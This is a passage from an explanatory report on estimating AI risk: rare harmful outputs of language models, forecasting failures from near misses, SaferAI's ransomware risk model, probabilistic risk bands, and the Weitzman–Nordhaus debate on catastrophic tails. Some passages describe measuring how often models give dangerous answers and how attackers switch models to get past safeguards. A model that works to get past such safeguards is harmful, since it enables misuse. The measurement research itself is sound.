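Angell and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the model instead of the questions. They sample from an altered copy that gives harmful answers more often, then reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But each estimate applies only to one exact wording of a question, and they consider a single estimate a poor guide to what will happen after release.

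For much rarer events, researchers have worked with very small models, where they can check their estimates. Wu and Hilton's paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) set up the standard test, which is to estimate how often a model given random text would pick one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton ran the models on more than four billion random inputs to find the true frequencies. Some of their estimation methods searched for inputs that trigger the token, and others extrapolated from the numbers inside the model as it processed ordinary inputs. The search methods were more accurate on average.

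Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in that comparison. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring the methods, but those probabilities would be unknown in practice. Without the adjustment, the searches often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. The best extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

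Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with many samples of the model's internal state, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the selection. If it keeps one sample in ten each round and takes nine rounds to reach the token, the estimated probability is one in a billion. The estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from the older extrapolation, but they varied more from token to token.

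Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. When Parulekar and Liu penalised low guesses heavily, the older method did better because it errs on the high side. They suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks might therefore prefer it. But someone who picks a high probability because the harm would be severe, and then multiplies it by the size of the harm to calculate the risk, counts the severity twice.

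These tests are still far from the conditions of a commercial model. The models have one to four layers, the inputs are random strings, and the event is a single token instead of a paragraph of bad advice. Even the "true" value is uncertain for the rarest events, since a one-in-a-billion event turns up only about four times in four billion inputs. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as evidence to combine with other tests, not as a guarantee.

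### Forecasting from near misses

A model that gives a safe answer may have come close to giving a harmful one. It can refuse two questions on the first try even though the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 1,000 for one and 1 in a billion for the other. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to predict failures that have not happened yet. They measure how likely each test question is to produce the unwanted behaviour, either from the model's own probabilities for each word or by asking the same question many times.

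The forecast depends on a regularity among the riskiest questions. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. The points tend to lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of questions. In terms of p, a straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of questions grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which the test covers 1,000 questions and the last two rows are forecasts:

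| How rare the question is | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The value of −ln p falls by a quarter from the first row to the second, so the forecast reduces it by another quarter in each later row. The riskiest of 1,000 questions has a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have about a 2% chance. A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably have seen no harmful answer.

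Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 requests for dangerous information to predict the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, this figure was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among all the questions, which is closer to the probability needed to calculate an expected loss. Starting from 1,000 questions, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

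An error of a factor of 20 in either direction would turn an expected loss of $50 into anything from $2.50 to $1,000. That range is too wide for setting an insurance premium, but it can still separate a failure expected every week from one expected once a century. The bigger worry is how far the line can be extrapolated. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test, and test and deployment questions always came from the same source. Real users ask new kinds of questions, and attackers change their questions when the old ones stop working.

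Later work shows that the forecast can fail whether or not the source changes. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts will almost certainly miss it, but ten billion uses will include it about a hundred times. If the test contains no prompts of that kind, the line describes only the other prompts and the forecast is too low. The line can also bend, because the highest scores may not rise as steadily as the method assumes.

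Schwarzer and Niekum used the forecast to predict the highest chance that a model would start its reply with an offensive word. They tested it on real chatbot prompts that the dataset marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example that they chose because the error was large. This is a much worse record than that of Jones and colleagues, who reported that one-third of their forecasts were too low. Still, an offensive first word is a narrow kind of failure, and other behaviours may be easier to predict.

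Their solution is to train the model so that its risk is easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the gap between the forecast from the test and the result in the deployment. A model could close that gap by becoming riskier on ordinary prompts, so the training only applies changes that would lower a prompt's risk. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, with a gentler version of the training, the typical improvement was about threefold. The simulated deployment must contain the rare kinds of prompt that cause trouble, so a developer who has never collected any can't use this method.

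## Can risk models and expert judgment supply the missing numbers?

Tests can show how often an AI model gives a dangerous answer, but not how many criminals will ask for one or how much damage they will do with it. There are no good base rates for these either, because criminals rarely disclose failed attempts. Risk modellers therefore split the unknown likelihood into smaller quantities, use data for those that have some, and ask experts to estimate the rest.

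In December 2025, SaferAI, which had rated the companies' safety frameworks, published one of the first attempts to do this for AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, with attackers ranging from amateurs who send phishing emails to a leading state's hackers who steal weapons designs.

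### One likelihood becomes several

All nine risk models have the same four factors:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The product of the first three is the expected number of successful attacks a year, so this is still likelihood times consequence. Separating them helps because AI can change one without changing the others. For example, it might attract new criminals without making any of them better at breaking in.

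The modellers split the chance of success further, into a chance for each step of an attack. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and assume that an attack fails if any step fails. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one worked, and the product of these estimates is the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefits and drawbacks of splitting an attack into steps. Experts can answer narrow questions more easily than broad ones, and their answers show which step stops most attacks. But a list of specific steps leaves out routes that someone judging the attack as a whole might have allowed for. Experts may also picture a different attack at each step, so that the product of their estimates describes no real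 attack. Small errors also compound. If an attack has nine steps and every estimate is 10% too high, the product is about 2.4 times the true value.

### A ransomware estimate from start to finish

The team published one of its nine calculations in full. It covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into medium-sized companies through flaws in public-facing software, then steal and encrypt the companies' data and demand a ransom. The first version assumes the criminals get no useful help from AI.

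To count the groups, the modellers start with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else. They assume that 200 of these are groups of the right size and that 40% of those groups attack companies of the right size, which leaves 80. If 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, 32 remain, and if 29% of those get in through software flaws, about ten remain. Some of these percentages are uncertain. The modellers found it unclear how many groups both steal and encrypt data, and other sources they cite put data theft at 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Using 90% instead of 40% would more than double both the number of groups and the expected loss.

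They estimated that a group makes 200 attempts a year, a figure between the roughly 150 its staff could manage and the 350 suggested by records of successful attacks. They put the chance of getting in at 60% and the chance of running malicious code at 50%. The other seven steps each have a chance between 65% and 90%, which gives an attempt a 6.4% chance of completing all nine. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. Three in ten victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom per successful attack is $165,000.

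| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Damage per success | $350,000 | $815,000 | $1.9 million |

With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the expected loss is 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

The modellers checked their estimate against recorded ransom payments. Their figures imply that the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If every affiliate worldwide earned about as much per person, ransoms would total $600 million, compared with the $813 million recorded for 2024. The totals are reassuringly close, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the estimated damage.

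### Why the best guesses are not enough

Multiplying the most likely values gives a single number that leaves out the ranges in the table. If the chance of success stays at 6.4%, using the low values for the other three factors gives a loss of $1.7 million a year, and using the high values gives $2.4 billion. Both results are improbable because all three most likely values would have to be wrong in the same direction.

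Monte Carlo sampling shows how probable the results in between are. A computer picks a random value for each factor, choosing values near the expert's best guess more often than those near the ends of the range. It multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this up to 100,000 times. Each run uses only one expert's estimates, so that a pessimist's number of attackers isn't combined with an optimist's estimate of the damage.

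The runs also correct an error in the simple multiplication. An expected loss needs the average of each factor, which can be well above the most likely value. For quantities such as the number of groups, the modellers use a curve with the average

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the lows and highs in the table were the limits, the average number of groups would be (1 + 40 + 40) / 6, or 13.5 instead of 10. Averaging the other ranges in the same way raises the expected loss from $102 million to about $180 million, although nobody's best guess has changed.

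### From benchmark scores to criminals

To add AI, the modellers had to link what it can do to what criminals achieve with it. They used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles ranked by how quickly the fastest human team solved each one, and BountyBench, a set of tasks involving real software flaws. The experts supposed that a certain task was the hardest one an AI could solve, then estimated each factor for criminals who had that AI. Once they have done this for several tasks, anyone can use a new AI's score to estimate the risk without another survey.

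The link is weak in places, partly because AI doesn't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 by difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the modellers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and no others. They also used Cybench to estimate success in ransom negotiations, because it includes puzzles about encryption, but they admit that neither benchmark suits that step. "Current" AI in the study means systems such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, which newer systems have long since overtaken.

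Recruiting experts was also hard. Of the 43 cybersecurity specialists the team approached, nine agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi study. Each had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, which can take up to a month of part-time work. The team could therefore use human experts for only one of the nine risk models, the ransomware model described above. For the others, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts, such as a malware engineer and a threat analyst, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

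### More risk in seven scenarios out of nine

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with current AI than without it. The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The expected loss rose most for phishing by amateurs, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

The simulated experts explained the exceptions by saying that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall may come from how the average is calculated. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the estimates without AI. Suppose the best guess for the number of attacking groups stays at 10, but the range shrinks from 1–40 to 8–12. The average falls from 13.5 to 10, so the expected loss drops by about a quarter.

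The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because quantities have no upper limit. They also disagreed more about quantities when they had to imagine more capable AI. Some answers suggest that the task was too hard. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

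The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half as large, the expected loss is an eighth as large. If each is 70% lower, the expected loss is about 37 times smaller. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons. The other eight results may therefore be too low, or the human estimates may be too high, and nobody has the data to tell which.

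For that scenario, the simulated experts' estimates with current AI run from $8.8 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, which is about 200 times as much. With an AI that could solve every benchmark task, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. Both ranges are for the *average* yearly loss. The estimates for current AI therefore imply a 5% chance that the average exceeds $1.75 billion, which is different from the chance of losing that much in a particular year. An insurer would need the chance for a particular year, which would have to come from an exceedance curve, and the study doesn't provide one.

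Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which attacks defenders should deal with first. Even that seems optimistic for the eight scenarios without human experts, because the simulated experts may underestimate some attacks more than others.

### Would broad bands be more honest?

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks for much rougher estimates over a much wider range of harms. Assessors work through an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, and the parts of society it could damage. For each scenario, they choose one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity levels. The top likelihood band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. A matrix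 then converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Assessors still break a scenario into steps. In a simple case, they multiply the chance that a dangerous ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If these chances are 90%, 10% and 1%, the result is 0.09%, or about one in 1,100.

Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because an exact probability for an unprecedented event implies knowledge that nobody has. Bands are also quicker to use, so assessors can consider many more scenarios. But a band can also imply too much precision. If assessors know each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere within a factor of 1,000. The ransomware estimate, which was based on far more data than most AI scenarios have, spans a factor of 200, too wide for a band that covers a factor of ten.

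When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method keeps the highest estimate. This prevents a majority from averaging away a warning, but it also pushes the result upwards. If five assessors are right on average and their errors have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the highest estimate will typically be about 14 times too high. With a larger team, the overestimate would typically be greater. The summary also reports only the highest risk level among the scenarios for each part of the system, so ten serious scenarios can look the same as one. A separate table shows the difference by counting the scenarios in each cell. When the paper appeared, the tool was still in its first user tests.

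### Attackers who change their plans

Both methods estimate the likelihood of an attack, but attackers choose what to attack. Cox raised this objection in 2008 to a formula that American agencies used to assess terrorism risk: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage.

Suppose an attacker strikes once a year and chooses between two power stations. An attack on either has a 50% chance of success. Success costs $100 million at the first station and $80 million at the second, so the attacker chooses the first, and the expected loss is $50 million. The owner spends the whole security budget on the first station and cuts the attacker's chance there to 10%. With the threat held fixed, the formula gives an expected loss of $10 million, a saving of $40 million. But the attacker will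 switch to the second station, where the expected loss is $40 million, so the actual saving is $10 million.

Cox recommended working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then choosing the defence that leaves the smallest loss. Here the owner should split the same budget between the stations, cutting an attack's chance of success by about 23 percentage points at the first and 17 at the second. The expected loss is then about $27 million at either station, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. The owner still has to guess what the attacker wants, but this is often easier than guessing the probability of an attack.

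Ransomware groups adapt. After police disrupted LockBit, a large ransomware supplier, in February 2024, the number of groups that publicly listed victims rose from 43 to 68. The average payout to LockBit's affiliates fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025. A 2023 estimate of the number of attackers or the damage they cause would soon have been badly out of date.

SaferAI leaves the defenders' response out of its nine risk models because it thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. It also assumes that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That would help, but if one developer blocks 90% of attackers, many of those blocked will try another company's model, so the risk will fall by less than 90%.

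Cox also warned that multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the factors rise and fall together. For example, there might be two equally likely futures. In one, AI is little help to attackers, and ten groups each have a 5% chance of success per attempt. In the other, it helps a lot, and 40 groups each have a 20% chance. Multiplying the average number of groups (25) by the average chance of success (12.5%) gives about 3.1 successes for each round of attempts. The true average is 4.25, which is 36% higher, because the future with more attackers is also the one where each is more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people.

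This objection matters much less for accidents. A model that misreads a wiring diagram doesn't look for the operator with the weakest checks.

### When the risk model itself is wrong

A range from a Monte Carlo run covers uncertainty about the numbers in a risk model, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. In *Probing the Improbable*, published in 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed why this matters most for very small probabilities. The full chance of a disaster has two parts:

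P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

"Sound" and "flawed" refer to the argument behind the estimate. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Reviewers think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe would be one in 1,000 if it did. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second part of the formula, a thousand times the published estimate. Even if more careful arithmetic within the same analysis lowered that estimate to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

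Experts sometimes base their calculations on a false assumption. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react, and making the rest of the calculation more precise could not have corrected that error.

The problem is serious for the lowest likelihood band. An assessor who puts a scenario below one in a trillion needs almost perfect confidence in the reasoning. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning is flawed, with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, gives a probability of one in a billion, a thousand times the top of the band. The ransomware estimate is less sensitive to such errors because the estimated loss is already large. If there is a 10% chance that the risk model is wrong and the true loss is ten times higher, the expected loss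 nearly doubles, from $102 million to $194 million.

The weak point of this objection is its estimate of the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Always setting that chance at one in 1,000 would make harmless activities look dangerous, since every safety argument could contain a mistake. A better estimate is the chance a reasonable person would assign without the argument. If that were one in ten million, the possibility of a flaw would add only one in ten billion to the original estimate of one in a billion. The objection is therefore strongest where people have little other reason to feel safe, as is often the case with new kinds of AI system.

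A second safety argument can help, but experts with the same training can overlook the same problems, just as separate teams of programmers have made the same mistakes.

### Attacks that nobody has listed

A risk model also leaves out events that its builders never thought of. SaferAI's team reduced the 560 possible combinations of its categories of attackers, targets and methods to nine, favouring attacks that had been common in the past. Murray and colleagues concede that this creates a bias against new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a worm. They think the bias may be acceptable for the next 12 months, because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk in that period.

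Within each scenario, these risk models set the chance of success by an unlisted route to zero. This causes little error when the listed routes have a high chance of success. But if the listed routes give an attacker one chance in 10,000 and an unlisted route gives one in 1,000, the true chance is about 11 times the estimate.

In 2025 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues proposed a remedy called "dark speculation". One group writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, including their causes and what could limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimate a probability and a cost for each story. Decision-makers combine these estimates into a distribution of losses, and the process starts again with new stories.

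Suppose a government's known scenarios have an expected loss of $5 million a year. A writer then describes an attack that nobody had considered, and the underwriters give it a one-in-2,000 chance per year and a cost of $20 billion. The new scenario adds $10 million a year to the expected loss, tripling it to $15 million.

Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers and the underwriters to work independently. This seems wise, because writers who had to estimate the risk in their own stories might drop the strangest ones, and underwriters who had helped to invent a story might overestimate its risk. Detailed stories are useful too, since an underwriter can assess a failed backup generator more easily than "loss of control". But people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. The underwriters would also have no claims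 records for AI catastrophes, so nobody could check their estimates, though experience with hurricanes or cyber insurance might make them more consistent than other experts.

### What the modellers say in reply

Murray and colleagues accept most of these limits. Their main defence is that explicit numbers show exactly where experts disagree. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may have very different futures in mind, and they can't discover this without giving more detail.

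For example, experts at their ransomware workshop disagreed about one factor, how many new attackers AI would bring in. Some expected few, because the main barrier is being accepted as an affiliate, and LockBit had asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download. Investigators could look for evidence by tracking how many new groups appear without links to an established supplier.

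The modellers also say that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and recorded damage stays level, the model needs review. But a range as wide as SaferAI's, from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, is much harder to test than a single bold prediction, because recorded losses of $20 million or $1 billion would both fit it. Testing is also difficult because victims hide attacks and investigators often can't tell whether the criminals used AI.

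Better data on one factor wouldn't narrow the range much either, because the team found that all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total. To make the estimate much more exact, investigators would have to learn more about the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage. Some of that work could start with records of failed attacks that police, insurers and security companies already hold but the modellers didn't have access to.

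## Does expected loss understate catastrophes?

People who say that expected loss understates catastrophes can mean two things. Some mean that analysts underestimate it because their data leave out the worst events. Others mean that even a correct figure would be a poor guide, because an accident that kills a million people is worse than a million accidents that kill one person each. An AI company could accept either claim without the other. Better statistics can correct an estimate that is too low, but they can't show how much worse one huge accident is than many small ones.

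### When a few events make up most of the loss

Suppose the losses from AI failures follow a Pareto distribution, a curve that statisticians use for quantities with rare but enormous extremes. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the chance that a loss is at least x million dollars is

P(loss ≥ x) = 1/xᵃ

where the exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare. With an exponent of 1.1, about one loss in 13 reaches $10 million and one in 158 reaches $100 million. The average loss is a/(a − 1), which here is 1.1/0.1, or $11 million.

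Few of the losses are close to that average. About 93% are smaller, and half are below $1.9 million. The next table compares this distribution with an exponential one that has the same average, but in which losses become rare much faster as their size increases.

| | Pareto, exponent 1.1 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $11 million | $11 million |
| Half of all losses are below | $1.9 million | $7.6 million |
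| Losses smaller than the average | 93% | 63% |
| Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of events | 66% | 6% |
| Share from the worst one in a million | 28% | 0.0015% |

An analyst who left out the worst 1% of events would miss 6% of the expected loss in the exponential case, but two-thirds of it in the heavy-tailed Pareto case.

If the exponent is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. The expected loss is the sum of contributions from an endless series of bands that double in size: $1–2 million, $2–4 million, $4–8 million and so on. With an exponent of 1.1, each band adds about 7% less than the band before it, so the total approaches $11 million. With an exponent of 1, every band adds about $0.7 million, so the total grows without limit. With an exponent below 1, each band adds more than the last.

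Real losses have a ceiling, such as everything a company owns or everyone alive, so the true expected loss is finite. But the ceiling may determine that figure. With an exponent of 0.8, a ceiling of $1 billion gives an expected loss of about $16 million per event, and $1 trillion gives about $75 million. Someone has to choose the ceiling, usually without any data on losses that large.

Many AI losses have a natural limit. An airline whose chatbot misquotes a fare loses at most the price of the tickets, so it can soon estimate its average refund. Losses from a fault in a model that hundreds of grid operators rely on have no such limit.

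### Why short records look reassuring

Suppose an insurer has a record of 50 AI failures whose losses follow the Pareto distribution above. There is a 60% chance that none of the 50 falls in the worst 1% of the distribution. When none does, the average recorded loss is about $3.8 million, barely a third of the true mean, and the insurer would see no sign in the record that it is too low.

Overestimates are less common but can be much larger. A single $5 billion loss would push the average of the 50 losses above $100 million. The errors cancel out over all possible records, but about nine records in ten give an average that is too low. Halving the typical error takes four times as many events when losses are thin-tailed, but about 2,000 times as many when the tail exponent is 1.1.

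The insurer could fit a Pareto curve to the record instead of averaging it. That uses the data better, because the pattern among moderate losses gives some information about the large ones. But with only 50 events, the estimate of an exponent of 1.1 could fall anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.4. The average loss would be $3.5 million at 1.4 and infinite at 0.8. The fit also assumes that the largest losses follow the same pattern as the rest.

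A new earthquake can be far larger than any on record. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, the earthquake that hit Japan in March 2011 was six times larger than the most powerful one previously measured there. If earthquakes varied as little as people's heights, this would have been like meeting a woman 20 feet tall.

AI has a much shorter record than earthquakes. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) model total losses as the sum of a random number of events, each with a random size. If AI causes two such events a year, the expected annual loss is $22 million using the true average loss per event, but $7.6 million using the average from a typical uneventful record. *Dark Speculation* also warns against judging future risks only by past experience, a habit it calls the "Lucretius problem".

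Critics are right that analysts underestimate expected loss when losses are heavy-tailed and records are short. This is no reason to abandon expected loss, because the $11 million figure was correct.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some catastrophes no finite amount of data is enough. The argument begins with an ordinary bell curve, which has thin tails. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that on such a curve, a result more than three standard deviations from the average happens only 0.13% of the time. But that figure assumes we know the standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread.

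Suppose an analyst estimates the spread of a bell curve from ten observations. The true spread might be larger than the estimate, and a larger spread makes extreme results far more likely. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a heavier-tailed one called Student's t. A result three standard deviations above the average is then about five times as likely as under the bell curve, and one eight standard deviations above is about ten billion times as likely. More observations make the tail thinner, but never as thin as the bell curve's.

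Weitzman then asked how much people should pay to protect themselves. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, and in the standard equation he used, its value rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. In the heavy tail, the probability of a collapse shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra dollar grows. The amount society should give up today for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

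He didn't take the infinity literally. To remove it, he set a floor under consumption, which depends on how highly society values its own survival. For an individual, he put the value of a life at roughly 100 times a year's consumption, and he thought that the figure for a whole civilisation should be much higher. If q is the probability of a catastrophe that ends civilisation and V is that multiple, his equations give

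share of consumption worth paying = qV / (1 + qV)

In Weitzman's example, q is 0.5% and V is 1,000, so the share is 83%. The share falls to 33% if V is 100 and rises to 98% if V is 10,000, though the expected loss of consumption is 0.5% in all three cases. The policy therefore depends almost entirely on V, which nobody knows how to measure.

Weitzman estimated a 5% chance that climate change would warm the planet by more than 10°C in about two centuries, and a 1% chance that it would do so by more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain", and argued that uncertainty about the probability of extreme outcomes is a reason to take them more seriously. Cohere, an AI company, reasoned the opposite way when it excluded autonomous models from its framework partly because studies of the likelihood were immature.

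His short list of comparable nightmares includes "runaway computer systems". He thought climate change was more worrying than the others, and gave reasons for asteroids and modified crops. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past collisions, and evolution has already tried countless genetic combinations like those in modified crops. He gave no such reason for computers. By his test of how much data and prior theory can bound the damage, advanced AI seems closer to climate change than to asteroids.

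### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later version, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), illustrates a test for tail dominance using a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners might first consider only earthquakes that happen at least once a century and ban building within 100 metres of the fault. They then repeat the analysis with once-in-1,000-year earthquakes, once-in-10,000-year ones and so on. If the best distance grows without limit, the tail dominates completely and there is no best policy. If the distance changes but eventually settles, Nordhaus calls this "weak tail dominance".

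The Pareto losses illustrate weak dominance. The expected loss is $3.8 million without the worst one in 100 events, $5.1 million without the worst one in 1,000, and $7.9 million without the worst one in a million. These figures approach the full expected loss of $11 million so slowly that any practical cut-off leaves out a large part of it.

Nordhaus disputed both assumptions behind the theorem. If the value of an extra dollar rises without limit, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of impact, even one in a number with a million zeros. No society behaves like that, and doing so would be hard to defend. He also argued that the tail of climate damage may not be heavy enough to produce the theorem's infinite result. Records from Antarctic ice suggest that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming, and a limit of that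 kind rules out the infinite result.

He then looked at how badly economies have collapsed, using ten-year changes in output for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. A Pareto curve fitted to the declines had an exponent of about 4.2, or about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. In his simplified version of the theorem, the infinite result requires a risk aversion at least one higher than the exponent. Risk aversion here measures how fast the value of an extra dollar rises as people get poorer. An exponent of 3 would require a risk aversion of 4, while Weitzman had used 2.

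The asteroid argument is convincing, but the economic data are weaker evidence about the worst cases. A ruined country can usually trade with others or receive aid, which would not be true after a global collapse, and no such collapse could appear in the data. The exponent also fell as Nordhaus looked at larger disasters, which suggests that the tail may get heavier further out. The observations for the most extreme declines all come from Liberia.

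Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted that nobody would pay everything to avoid a catastrophe, but argued that removing the infinity, which economists can easily do, leaves a large number that depends on exactly how they removed it. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of equation for the value of money in his own climate models. Their positions were closer by the time of Nordhaus (2011), *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, which found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. In the 2010 draft, Nordhaus had named "robotic enslavement" among the tail events that deserve attention.

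The earthquake test is probably the most useful part of this debate for an AI developer. A developer can recalculate its expected loss with several cut-offs and publish all the results. Readers can rely on the total if it hardly changes, but if it triples, it depends on events that nobody has observed.

### A million deaths at once

Now suppose the estimates are correct. One hazard kills one person every year. Another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected loss of one death a year, so anyone who ranks hazards by expected loss must rank them equally.

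One reason to fear the second hazard more is that nobody can learn from it in time. After the first few single deaths, investigators can find the cause and perhaps remove it, so the yearly toll may fall, whereas a million deaths would come before the first investigation. Weitzman made a similar point about greenhouse gases. He argued that waiting to see how bad the problem gets is risky because about 35% of added carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century, and 20% after 1,000 years. Some AI decisions are just as hard to reverse. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded.

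Expected loss can also understate the risk of ruin. Suppose a company worth $100 million earns an extra $2 million a year from an AI system that has a 1% yearly chance of bankrupting it. The expected gain is 0.99 × $2 million − 0.01 × $100 million, or $980,000 a year. Yet a company that keeps the system for a century has a 63% chance of going bankrupt. The expected gain is an average over many such companies, so it is a poor guide for an owner who has only one, or for humanity, which has no others to average over.

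Large accidents may also do damage beyond the deaths they cause. A disaster that kills a million people could overwhelm hospitals, bring down a government or end public trust in a technology. Many people also feel that losing a whole community at once is worse than the same number of deaths spread across a country over a century.

The formula can account for much of this as a larger consequence. If bankruptcy also costs the company a century of future earnings, its loss is $300 million instead of $100 million, and the expected gain becomes an expected loss of about $1 million a year. If a disaster would cause another 200,000 deaths because hospitals fail, its total is 1.2 million deaths. If people can learn from early accidents, expected deaths from the first hazard fall in later years. An analyst who makes these corrections and then multiplies the result by an extra "catastrophe factor"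 counts the same harm twice.

There are also good reasons to treat the two hazards as equal once all their consequences are counted. In a country of ten million people, each person has a one-in-ten-million chance of dying from either hazard in a given year. A person who dies loses as much whether or not others die too. Giving extra weight to catastrophes can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator with $100 million can either prevent ten ordinary deaths or reduce the expected deaths from a catastrophe by one. If the regulator gives each catastrophic death 20 times the weight of an ordinary one, it will choose the second option, and on average nine more people will die. The ten ordinary deaths are also almost certain to follow from that choice, while the catastrophe would probably never have happened even without the spending.

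Extinction is different because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. The formula doesn't determine whether those lives count, or how much, which is an ethical question. But someone who does count them can include them in the consequence, which makes the expected loss far larger.

### Measures that separate the two hazards

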